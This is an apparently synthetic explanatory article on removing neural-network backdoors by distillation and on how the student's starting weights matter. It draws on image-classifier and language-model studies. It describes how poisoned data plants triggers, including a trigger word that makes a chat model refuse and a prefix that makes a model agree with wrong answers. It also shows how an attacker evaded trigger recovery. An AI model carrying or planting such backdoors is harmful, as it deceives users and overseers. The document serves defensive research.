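# Distillation as a way to remove backdoors, and how the result depends on the student's initialization

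## What are backdoors, distillation and student initialization?

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger may be a patch of pixels in a photograph, a word in a sentence, or a broader condition such as the topic of a question. On all other inputs the network behaves much like one without a backdoor, so people who download it can use it for a long time without noticing anything wrong.

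One proposed way to remove a backdoor is distillation, in which a second network, the student, learns to imitate the suspect network, the teacher, on ordinary inputs that don't contain the trigger. The hope is that the student learns only the useful behaviour, because ordinary inputs don't bring out the planted behaviour. How well this works depends on the student's initialization, the values of its weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes) before distillation begins.

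### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

The standard method for planting a backdoor goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). *BadNets* took a training set of handwritten digits, picked a share of the images at random, and added copies with a false label and a trigger of one or more bright pixels in the bottom-right corner. It then trained an ordinary network on the enlarged set without changing the architecture. Training reduces the error on all examples together, and a network can predict the false labels on the poisoned copies by detecting the trigger and letting it override the shape of the digit. In the trained digit network, *BadNets* identified filters that only detected the trigger.

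In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) put a backdoor in a network that classifies photographs. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. They pasted a 3 × 3 pixel checkerboard into the bottom-right corner of 10% of the training images and labelled those images "airplane" (class 0). After training, the network classified every test image with the checkerboard as an airplane, but it still classified 85.65% of unpatched images correctly.

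The same method works on language models. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) inserted a made-up trigger word, "BadMagic", at random places in instructions and replaced the proper answers with a fixed refusal. It then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, on a mixture of poisoned and clean examples. For this task, it drew 500 training and 200 test instructions from a public collection. The fine-tuned model refused 94.5% of the time when the trigger was present and 2.5% of the time when it was absent. The unpoisoned model refused less than 1% of the time in either case.

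Their training objective explains why such a model is hard to spot:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_c), y_c) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_b), y_b)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $x_c$ is a clean prompt, $y_c$ is its proper answer, $x_b$ is a prompt containing the trigger, and $y_b$ is the answer the attacker wants. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's output is from the target, and $\lambda$ sets how much the backdoor term counts. The first term is the objective of an honest developer, so an attacker who minimizes the whole expression also trains the model to behave well on clean prompts.

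### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

A backdoored model's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which it shows the planted behaviour. Its clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that it answers correctly.

An invented example shows how two networks can have similar clean accuracy but very different ASRs. Out of 1,000 test photographs, a network without a backdoor classifies 860 correctly and a backdoored network 856, so their clean accuracies are 86.0% and 85.6%. Of these photographs, 100 show airplanes. With the checkerboard pasted onto the other 900, the network without a backdoor mistakes 9 of them for airplanes, an ASR of 1%, while the backdoored network classifies all 900 as airplanes, an ASR of 100%. Someone who tests only on clean photographs sees a difference of four images in a thousand, which could easily be chance.

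A backdoor can leave a model's error on clean images almost unchanged. In Gu and colleagues' digit experiments, a backdoor whose trigger forced one chosen label raised that error by at most 0.17 percentage points. When the trigger instead shifted every digit to the next one up, the average error on clean images fell from 0.50% to 0.48%. Gu and colleagues concluded that validation on clean images alone cannot detect the attack.

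A clean model's attack success rate (ASR) is not always zero, so the same ASR can mean different things on different tasks. In the sentiment-classification task of *BackdoorLLM*, the unpoisoned Llama-2-7B-Chat gave the attacker's answer on 53.66% of triggered inputs. A defence that reduced a backdoored model's ASR to about 50% on that task would have removed all of the backdoor's measurable effect, while an ASR of 50% on the refusal task would mean that the backdoor still worked on half of the triggered inputs.

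Poisoning does not always create a working backdoor. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that a backdoor meant to steer the sentiment of a language model's answers worked in models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed completely in those with 7 and 70 billion. Where a backdoor did work, results on untriggered prompts were mostly close to a clean model's. However, a backdoor meant to switch off refusals also affected responses to untriggered prompts in the 8- and 12-billion-parameter models. An experiment on removal therefore has to report the ASR before and after the attempted removal, and preferably in a clean model too.

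### The defender does not know the trigger

Defenders who knew the trigger could remove the backdoor by training the network on clean examples with the trigger added and the correct labels attached, but they usually do not know it. *NBA* (Ying and Wu, 2023) describes a common situation in which a user receives a trained network and a small amount of clean data, which cannot activate the backdoor, but no details of how the network was trained. In the experiments in both *NBA* and *Neural Attention Distillation*, the defender has 5% of the clean training set.

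A defender has no realistic chance of finding a text trigger by guessing. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a model that answers factual questions correctly unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. The model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the trigger is four tokens long. There are about $6 \times 10^{18}$ possible four-token strings, and the defender doesn't know the trigger's length or even that there is one.

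Some methods for recovering triggers work well against an attacker who takes no precautions. Khilar's method compares the suspect weights with those of the clean base model and several harmless fine-tunes of it. It ranked a token from the trigger first for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small language models. But when the attacker added Khilar's statistic to the training loss as a penalty, recovery fell to 0 of 2 at every penalty strength, while the attack success rate stayed at 100%. It would therefore be useful to have a way to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger, and distillation may provide one.

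### How a student learns from a teacher

A classifier computes a score for every class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Ordinary training uses only the correct label. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) proposed training a small network on all the probabilities that a larger one produces, because the probabilities of the wrong answers carry information too. In the paper's example, a good network shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very small probability, but still one many times larger than it gives "carrot". That ratio reflects some of what the network has learned about which classes resemble each other.

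Such small probabilities have hardly any effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues soften them with a temperature $T$. If $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, the probability becomes

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the usual formula. Suppose the teacher's logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are about 0.997, 0.002 and 0.00005. At $T = 5$, which Ying and Wu use, they are about 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09. The order is the same, but the second and third probabilities are now large enough for the student to learn from.

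The student computes its own probabilities $q_i$ at the same temperature, and training reduces the distance between the two sets. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when student and teacher agree exactly and positive otherwise. For the softened teacher above and a student that assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, it is about 0.08. Many papers write the loss as a cross-entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, which differs from the KL divergence only by a term that depends on the teacher. With a fixed teacher, both therefore give the same training. When the student also trains on correct labels, Hinton and colleagues multiply the softened part of the loss by $T^2$, because its gradients shrink roughly as $1/T^2$ and would otherwise have too little influence.

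Training averages this loss over a transfer set, the inputs on which the student imitates the teacher. A defender uses clean inputs, so the loss does not directly constrain what the student does when a trigger appears. Two students with the same low loss may behave quite differently on triggered inputs.

A student can learn something that its transfer set leaves out. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the transfer set of a digit classifier, so the student never saw one in training. It misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and after the researchers corrected a single bias term, it classified 98.6% of them correctly. Threes share strokes with other digits, and the teacher's softened outputs for an 8 or a 2 include a probability for "3". Clean photographs contain nothing that resembles a checkerboard trigger in this way. The experiment is therefore not evidence that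 backdoors transfer, but it shows that the trigger's absence from the transfer set is not enough to prove that they can't.

A teacher language model can pass on its behaviour in two forms, one of which is logit distillation. A language model produces text one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In logit distillation, the student is trained to match these probabilities at every position. (Despite the name, the targets are normally probabilities, not raw logits.) Storing tens of thousands of numbers per position takes a lot of space, so implementations often keep only the largest. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) keeps the top 32.

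In sequence distillation, the student sees only text that the teacher has written. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) introduced the method for machine translation. A trained teacher translates the training sentences, and the student trains on those translations as ordinary data. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for translation, calls this hard distillation, and calls training on the teacher's probabilities soft distillation. The difference matters to a defender because soft distillation gives the student more information about the teacher. A sampled token shows only which token was chosen, while the probabilities also show how likely each alternative was, including any slight bias that a backdoor might leave on clean inputs.

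### Four starting points for the student

The experiments on backdoor removal, and the neighbouring work on removing unwanted capabilities, use students that begin in four different places.

| Student | Weights before distillation | Backdoor present at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Random values | No |
| Compromised-start | A copy of the backdoored model's weights | Yes, all of it |
| Partly re-initialized | A copy of the backdoored or suppressed model, with some weights replaced by, or mixed with, random values | Possibly in part |
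| Shared-base | The clean base model that the attacker fine-tuned to make the teacher | No, but the weights are close to the teacher's |

A fresh student costs the most, since it has to learn everything again. The partly re-initialized student is an attempt to pay less. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, work on unwanted capabilities rather than backdoors. They begin with a model that they have already trained to suppress the capability, and damage a copy of it according to

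$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. At $\alpha = 0$ the student is an exact copy. At $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$ it is a fresh student. In between, the old weights shrink and noise covers part of what remains, and distillation then repairs the damage. Lee and colleagues judge the result with a relearning test, a brief fine-tuning on the removed behaviour to see how fast it returns.

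If the student starts as an exact copy of the backdoored teacher, the two networks agree on every input. The KL divergence and its gradient are then zero, so training changes neither the weights nor the backdoor. A defence that starts from the backdoored weights therefore needs a different teacher or an additional loss. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the backdoored network on clean data and use it as the teacher, with the original backdoored network as the student. They also match maps of the networks' internal activity instead of output probabilities. Ying and Wu follow the same two steps but match outputs as well. In both defences the suspect network is the student, whereas in most other uses of distillation against backdoors it is the teacher.

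People often confuse two of the four conditions, because "initialized from the teacher" sounds like "initialized from the model the teacher came from". If $\theta_0$ is the weights of a clean base model and $\Delta$ is the change made by the attacker's fine-tuning, the backdoored model is $\theta_0 + \Delta$. A compromised-start student begins at $\theta_0 + \Delta$, with the backdoor already present, so the experiment tests whether training removes it. A shared-base student begins at $\theta_0$, without the backdoor, so the experiment tests whether imitation introduces it. If the student has the backdoor at the end, training failed to remove it in the first experiment and transmitted it in the second, and neither result implies the other.

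The phrase "same initialization" fits both, which probably explains the confusion. In research on subliminal learning, where a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no meaningful connection to that trait, the phrase normally refers to a shared base, as in the experiments of Dubiński and colleagues. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the effect does not strictly require a shared base.

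A defender who has the suspect model can initialize the student with a copy of its weights. A shared-base student also requires the original base model and some reason to trust it, which is realistic when the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a well-known public model. If the attacker poisoned the base model's training data, no clean $\theta_0$ exists.

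## Does distilling into a newly initialized network remove a backdoor?

A newly initialized student has no backdoor, so any backdoor it has after training must have come through the teacher's outputs. If every input in the transfer set is clean, those outputs include no example of the planted behaviour. For example, a teacher that labels every picture containing a checkerboard as an airplane still labels a clean picture of a truck as a truck, so the student's training data never pairs a checkerboard with "airplane".

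A student with a low loss on clean pictures could still respond to a checkerboard in many ways. The attacker's answer, "airplane", is only one of them, and neither random weights nor clean pictures make it more likely than the others. On a ten-class task, a student that the patch reduced to guessing would still answer "airplane" only about one time in ten.

### How often would a student meet the trigger?

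A defender can seldom be sure that a large transfer set is perfectly clean. If a share $p$ of all inputs contains the trigger, a student that sees $n$ different inputs meets $np$ triggered ones on average, and it meets at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For 50,000 inputs, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, this gives:

| Share of inputs with the trigger | Expected number in 50,000 | Chance of at least one |
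|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 500 | almost 100% |

A trigger like Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" will almost never appear in the transfer set unless someone tampers with the set. A common word or visual feature could appear often enough to reach the lower rows without tampering.

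A student may not learn the trigger even if it appears a few times in the transfer set. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) distilled backdoored language models of 3 to 4 billion parameters into smaller models from the same families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma). The trigger was the string "tq", and the planted behaviour was a fixed refusal. They subtracted the refusal rate on six other two-letter strings from the rate on "tq", because a student that refuses after any odd string has not learned the specific trigger. When none of the 3,000 prompts in the transfer set contained the trigger, the difference was within 0.004 of zero in every family.

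They then varied the number of triggered prompts for the Qwen student, the smallest of the three. With the trigger at the end of the prompt, 60 triggered prompts gave a difference of 0.008, while 150 gave 0.513. If the number of triggered prompts matters, a student trained on 50,000 inputs would reach 150 if 0.3% of them contained the trigger. If the share matters, the threshold is between 2% and 5%. The experiment changed the number and the share together, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

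*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) likewise found that earlier backdoors in language models mostly fail to transfer, and hypothesizes that their triggers are too rare in the data people use for distillation. Neither result strictly tests a newly initialized student. The student models used by Sumit and colleagues started as existing chat models, which lacked the teacher's backdoor but already had most of their abilities.

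### Tests on image classifiers

Yoshida and Fujino (2020) made an early proposal to use distillation in this way in *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation*. Their defender distills the backdoored classifier on clean, unlabelled images. Not needing labels is important because a defender with plenty of clean labelled images could train a new classifier instead. Yoshida and Fujino reported that the distilled network performed as well as one that had never had a backdoor. A companion paper, *Countermeasure and Identifying Poison Data against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2020), also used distillation to identify the poisoned training data.

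Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, later tested more kinds of backdoor. They trained ten teachers on CIFAR-10, each with a different backdoor, and distilled each one on 10,000 clean images. None of the backdoors reached the student. Some did when synthetic or unrelated images replaced the clean ones, so the result does not extend to distillation on every kind of input.

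The largest test is in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The paper is mainly about an attack built to survive distillation, but it first tested four ordinary backdoors for comparison. The teacher was a ResNet-50 and the student a ResNet-18, a smaller architecture, so the student could not have started as a copy of the teacher.

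| Backdoor | Teacher's ASR | Student's ASR | Student's clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.50% |
| Small patch (BadNets) | 99.11% | 0.11% | 70.97% |
| Reflection (Refool) | 97.73% | 0.80% | 70.45% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 99.98% | 0.09% | 70.75% |
| Faint overlay (Blend) | 99.89% | 0.10% | 70.37% |

With 1,000 classes, random guessing would pick the attacker's class 0.1% of the time, so three of the four backdoors left no measurable trace. The students were also no less accurate than a student of a clean teacher.

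Lee, Kim and colleagues also tested the assumption that the backdoor is inactive on clean inputs. They found the channels (groups of neurons that respond to the same feature) that contributed most to the attacker's class on triggered images, and ranked them against ordinary channels on 20,000 clean images. The four most important channels ranked at about the 1st percentile for the warping backdoor and about the 20th for the patch and the overlay. These channels are only weakly active on clean images, but still active, which matters when a student copies more than the teacher's outputs.

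### Copying the teacher's internal activity

All these image tests used thousands of clean images or more. A defender who has only a few needs to get more information out of each one. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *MEDIC*, do this by training a clone with the same architecture as the backdoored network. The clone starts from random weights, and each of its neurons has a counterpart in the original. Besides learning the correct labels, it learns to reproduce the original's internal activations by minimizing

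$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clone}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_i w_i(x)\left(\frac{f^*_i(x)-f^c_i(x)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $f^*_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in the backdoored network on image $x$, and $f^c_i(x)$ is the activation of its counterpart in the clone. Dividing by $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of the neuron's activation, puts neurons that vary a little and neurons that vary a lot on the same scale. The weight $w_i(x)$ determines how closely the clone has to match that neuron on that image.

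If all the weights were equal, the clone would copy the trigger detectors along with everything else. MEDIC therefore gives a neuron a high weight only if its activation on the image is unusual and also affects the classification:

$$w_i(x) = \sqrt{\operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\tau\,\frac{|f^*(x)-\mu|}{\sigma}\right)\cdot \operatorname{softmax}_i\big(\tau\, g(x)\big)}$$

The vector $\mu$ contains the neurons' average activations, and $g(x)$ measures how sensitive the classification loss is to a change in each one. The softmax turns logits into probabilities. A larger constant $\tau$ concentrates the weight on fewer neurons, which is the opposite of what a higher temperature does in distillation.

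Suppose an invented network with three neurons processes a picture of a truck that contains no trigger. The first neuron detects wheels, and its activation is 3 standard deviations from its average, with a $g$ of 2. The second detects the trigger and also has a $g$ of 2, but its activation is only 0.2 standard deviations from its average because the trigger is absent. The third is 2 standard deviations from its average but hardly affects the answer, with a $g$ of 0.1. At $\tau = 0$ all three weights are equal. At $\tau = 1$ they are 0.57, 0.14 and 0.13, and at $\tau = 5$ they are about 0.70, 0.0006 and 0.0005, so the clone copies the wheel detector and almost nothing else.

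Xu and colleagues tested nine backdoors, most of them on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the clean data (2,500 images). They compared MEDIC with other defenses, including fine-tuning on clean data, fine-pruning (which removes neurons that clean inputs barely activate and then fine-tunes the rest) and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD). The table shows the ASR for four of the backdoors and the mean over all nine.

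| Backdoor | Before | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD | MEDIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with correct labels (Clean Label) | 100.0% | 89.2% | 99.6% | 95.9% | 16.8% |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 94.5% | 68.3% | 41.9% | 55.8% | 1.5% |
| Patch with false labels (BadNets) | 100.0% | 3.2% | 5.1% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Photo filter | 100.0% | 62.0% | 56.6% | 47.9% | 17.8% |
| Mean of all nine | 89.2% | 48.4% | 41.7% | 37.0% | 8.2% |

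Fine-tuning and MEDIC both lowered mean clean accuracy from 89.2% to 87.1%. MEDIC's advantage comes from the backdoors that are hard to remove. On BadNets, which fine-tuning already removes, MEDIC was no better than the other methods.

The random start does not explain the whole difference, since MEDIC also uses a different loss from the other methods. When Xu and colleagues left out the importance weights, so that the clone matched all neurons equally, the ASR fell only to 36% on average. NAD achieves about the same ASR, even though it starts from the backdoored weights. Matching internal activity therefore weakens the protection that a random start provides, and MEDIC works because it matches selectively.

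A simplified case shows how a backdoor can reappear in a randomly initialized network in this way. Suppose a neuron computes $w \cdot x$ from $d$ input values. If the clone's neuron gives the same output on $d$ linearly independent clean images, its weights must equal $w$. It then also gives the same response, $w \cdot \delta$, to a trigger $\delta$, even though no image contained $\delta$. Real networks are nonlinear, and matching a neuron that outputs zero on every clean image constrains the clone's weights much less. But the trigger channels in the ImageNet experiment did have some nonzero outputs on clean images.

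Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, provide some independent evidence on how the distillation method affects whether a backdoor transfers. They distilled the same teacher into three students of other architectures, once by matching outputs and once by matching internal features. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, attack success rates were 70% to 81% with output matching and 92% to 99% with feature matching. On CIFAR-10 the difference was small, and output matching gave the higher rate for one of the three students. Because they designed their backdoor to survive distillation, its overall success is little evidence about ordinary backdoors.

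### When does relearning provably protect?

The experiments cover particular triggers and networks. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, proved a more general version of the argument for functions that answer 0 or 1. They describe a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$ from some class of functions.
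2. Chance picks one input from the distribution, $x^*$, as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender relearns the suspect function from its outputs. To check an input, the defender uses the suspect function to label $m-1$ random inputs, then predicts the checked input's label from those labels alone. It repeats this many times with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function's output, the defender rejects the input. Each vote resembles the prediction of a newly initialized student, because it depends on the suspect function only through a sample of its outputs.

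A vote can be wrong because the sample includes an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ, which happens with probability at most $(m-1)\varepsilon$. It can also be wrong even though every label was right, which for the best learners happens with probability at most $d/m$. Here $d$ is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible combination of labels. So the defender needs a sample small enough to miss the backdoor but large enough to learn the function.

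Christiano and colleagues set $m$ to about $1/(5\varepsilon)$. Each sample then contains a corrupted label at most a fifth of the time, which is rare enough for the majority vote to correct. With enough votes, the defender wins with probability of at least about $1 - 3d/m$. If $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, $m$ is 200,000 and the defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time. If the backdoor affects one input in 10,000, $m$ is 2,000 and the bound guarantees nothing. They also proved that no strategy can do better by more than a constant factor.

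Real backdoors often violate the theorem's assumptions. The most important assumption is that the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has fixed the honest function. If attackers could choose the trigger freely, the honest and backdoored functions would be interchangeable and no defence would work in general. Real attackers do choose their triggers, often using patterns that never appear in ordinary data. A learner's accuracy on typical inputs doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on inputs with such patterns. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the successful experimental results with checkerboards and warped images.

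The guarantee also requires unrealistic sample sizes for neural networks, whose VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. With a VC dimension of ten million, it would require more than 30 million samples per vote and would cover only backdoors that affect fewer than one input in 150 million. Real networks usually learn from far less data than worst-case bounds require, so this is a weakness of the guarantee more than of the method.

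Computing time is a further limit, because the learner in the proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues obtain a fast defence for classes that a fast algorithm can learn. But for the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, they proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that no fast defence exists, because an attacker can scramble a circuit in a way that makes the backdoor impossible to recognize. Relearning does not help, since no fast algorithm can relearn such circuits from examples.

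### What a fresh start costs

A newly initialized student has to learn the whole task again, which takes many passes through the data. In the ImageNet experiment, distillation took 100 passes, compared with 90 for ordinary training of the same kind of network. Hong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 students needed 170 passes through their 10,000 images.

Clean data is often a bigger problem than computing time. Xu and colleagues compared several ways of training a new network on small subsets of CIFAR-10. With 2% of the data, matching the teacher's internal activations preserved nearly all of the original accuracy, whereas ordinary distillation and training without a teacher lost a noticeable amount. Matching activations would therefore help a defender who has few images, but it can also bring back the backdoor.

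Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, compared students with different starting weights. An encoder turns an image into a list of features that other people use to build classifiers. They distilled backdoored encoders using 5% of the clean pre-training data and four different teachers, each a partly repaired copy of the backdoored encoder. For one of their two attacks, classifiers built on the backdoored encoder had an average accuracy of 75.9% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.2%. Averaged over the four teachers, students that started from the backdoored weights ended with an accuracy of 67.8% and an ASR of 24.3%. Newly initialized students had a lower ASR, 17.8%, but also a lower accuracy, 61.1%.

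The accuracy loss was much worse with some teachers. On a traffic-sign task, one newly initialized student reached only 32.7% accuracy, while a student that started from compromised weights reached 75.4% with the same teacher. Han and colleagues avoided most of this loss by first training the random network on the clean images without a teacher, then distilling. Average accuracy rose to 68.8%, and the ASR stayed low, at 18.7%.

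These ASRs overstate how much of the backdoor survived. Han and colleagues count every triggered image that the classifier assigns to the attacker's class, including images that belong to that class. On a task with ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier would have an ASR of 10%, and one of their newly initialized students had an ASR of 11.9%. However, their teachers had already lost much of the backdoor before distillation began, so the low ASRs are not due entirely to the random initialization.

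Researchers have hardly tested large language models with newly initialized students, probably mainly because of the cost. Sumit and colleagues used a transfer set of 3,000 answers of at most 128 tokens each, fewer than 400,000 tokens in total. That is enough to adjust a model that can already write, but far too little to teach a randomly initialized network to write. Such a student would need closer to the amount of text developers use for pre-training, and the teacher would have to process or generate all of it. Lee, Foote and colleagues ran the nearest equivalent experiments, on unwanted capabilities, and they too looked for ways to avoid a completely random start.

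Defences for language models can avoid training a new network from scratch by keeping the suspect weights. For example, *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) identifies a likely trigger, then makes two copies of the poisoned model. One copy is frozen and given only clean prompts, and the other is trained to give the same answers when the trigger is present.

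## What happens when the student starts from the backdoored weights?

A student that starts from the backdoored weights can already do its task, so a few passes through a small clean dataset may be enough training. But training on clean images doesn't directly push the student to change its response to a trigger.

The effect of clean fine-tuning alone varies a lot between backdoors. Li and colleagues fine-tuned networks with six different backdoors on 5% of the clean training data. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.9% to 9.2% for a wave pattern, but only from 99.2% to 75.1% for a "clean-label" attack, in which the attacker adds a patch only to correctly labelled images.

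### How Neural Attention Distillation works

In Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), the student is the backdoored network itself and the teacher is a fine-tuned copy with fixed weights. The student trains on clean images to classify them correctly and to match the teacher's attention maps for those images at several depths.

An attention map shows where in an image a layer responds most strongly. Each channel of the layer produces a grid of activations, and NAD squares these grids and adds them together:

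$$A(F^l) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i^l|^2$$

Here $F_i^l$ is the grid from channel $i$ of layer $l$, and $C$ is the number of channels. The distance between the teacher's map and the student's is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NAD}}^l = \left\| \frac{A(F_T^l)}{\|A(F_T^l)\|_2} - \frac{A(F_S^l)}{\|A(F_S^l)\|_2} \right\|_2$$

Dividing each map by its own length means that only the pattern counts, and the overall strength of the activations does not. The full loss adds these distances to the ordinary classification loss:

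$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(f_S(x), y) + \beta \sum_{l=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}_{\text{NAD}}^l\right]$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the attention term, and $K$ is the number of depths, which is three in the main experiments. A larger $\beta$ removes more of the backdoor but eventually damages the network. At $\beta = 50{,}000$, one network lost more than half of its accuracy.

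Suppose a layer has two channels and four positions. On a clean image, the ordinary channel has activations of 1, 2, 1 and 1 in both networks. The other channel detects the trigger. In the student it responds weakly at the last position, with activations of 0, 0, 0 and 1, but fine-tuning has silenced it in the teacher. Summing the squared activations at each position gives a map of 1, 4, 1 and 2 for the student and 1, 4, 1 and 1 for the teacher. After normalization, the maps are about 0.21 apart, mostly because of the last position, so training lowers the student's activity there. Both channels contribute 1 to the map at that position, so training pushes them down equally, and the classification loss has to keep the ordinary channel useful.

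Li and colleagues argue that adding up the channels helps because a trigger's effect may be scattered across many of them. They also argue that the maps pass a training signal to backdoor neurons that clean images do not activate. But the formula squares each activation, and the derivative of a square is zero at zero, so the signal can reach only neurons that are at least slightly active. In Lee, Kim and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, trigger channels responded faintly to clean images, which suggests that this condition often holds.

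### How far the attack success rate falls

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) reduced the average attack success rate of the six backdoors from 99.0% to 7.2%, while accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. The attack success rate was still 35.9% with 1% of the clean data, but close to zero with 20%.

Besides fine-tuning the backdoored network to make a teacher, Li and colleagues trained teachers from random weights on the same 5% of the data. A teacher with the student's architecture lowered the ASR of a checkerboard backdoor from 100% to 4.6%, but the student's accuracy fell from 85.7% to 74.5% because the teacher was only 61.2% accurate. A fine-tuned teacher is more accurate, but it may still have part of the backdoor. When training continued for 20 passes instead of the usual 10, the student began to overfit to its partly cleaned teacher, so Li and colleagues recommend stopping early.

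Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, extended the method (ARGD for short). NAD compares each of the student's maps with the teacher's map at the same depth. ARGD also compares the relations between depths. It resizes the maps and measures the distance $E^{ij}$ between those at depths $i$ and $j$, then penalizes the student where its distances differ from the teacher's:

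$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{edge}} = \frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left(E_T^{ij} - E_S^{ij}\right)^2$$

Another term lets each student map learn from teacher maps at other depths, with more weight on the depths that a learned score rates as most similar. Ying and Wu's later variant also matches outputs.

The table shows the ASR that remained after each method, in percent. The 2021 columns come from Li and colleagues and the 2022 columns from Xia and colleagues. Both used 5% of the clean data and 10 passes.

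| Backdoor | Fine-tuning, 2021 | NAD, 2021 | Fine-tuning, 2022 | NAD, 2022 | ARGD, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 17.2 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Optimized patch (Trojan) | 71.8 | 19.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Overlay (Blend) | 36.6 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Clean-label | 75.1 | 9.2 | 11.4 | 9.6 | 5.3 |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 9.2 | 2.5 | 9.1 | 11.8 | 1.8 |
| Reflection (Refool) | 14.4 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
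| Mean | 37.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 2.4 |

All of these methods can lower the ASR sharply, so a student that starts from backdoored weights does not always end up with a visible backdoor. It is less certain how much the distillation itself contributes. NAD was far better than fine-tuning in the 2021 paper, hardly better in the 2022 paper, and only moderately better in Xu and colleagues' tests. Some of the 2022 backdoors were weaker to begin with, but the Trojan backdoor started at almost 100% in both the 2021 and 2022 papers. Fine-tuning alone left it at 71.8% in 2021 and 3.6% in 2022. Details of the training procedure, such as how it crops and alters the images, may matter as much as the attention loss.

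### How quickly the backdoor returns

A low ASR shows that the original trigger no longer works, but the network may still retain most of what made it work. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, checked this with a relearning test. They put four kinds of backdoor into CIFAR-10 networks by poisoning 5% of the training images, and cleaned the networks with five recent methods. Then they fine-tuned each network for five passes over 1,000 images, 1 to 10 of which were poisoned, depending on the backdoor. They also fine-tuned a network that had never had a backdoor on the same images.

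| Network | Mean ASR after cleaning | Mean ASR after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Pruning (ANP) | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning (I-BAU) | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning (FT-SAM) | 3.0% | 87.3% |
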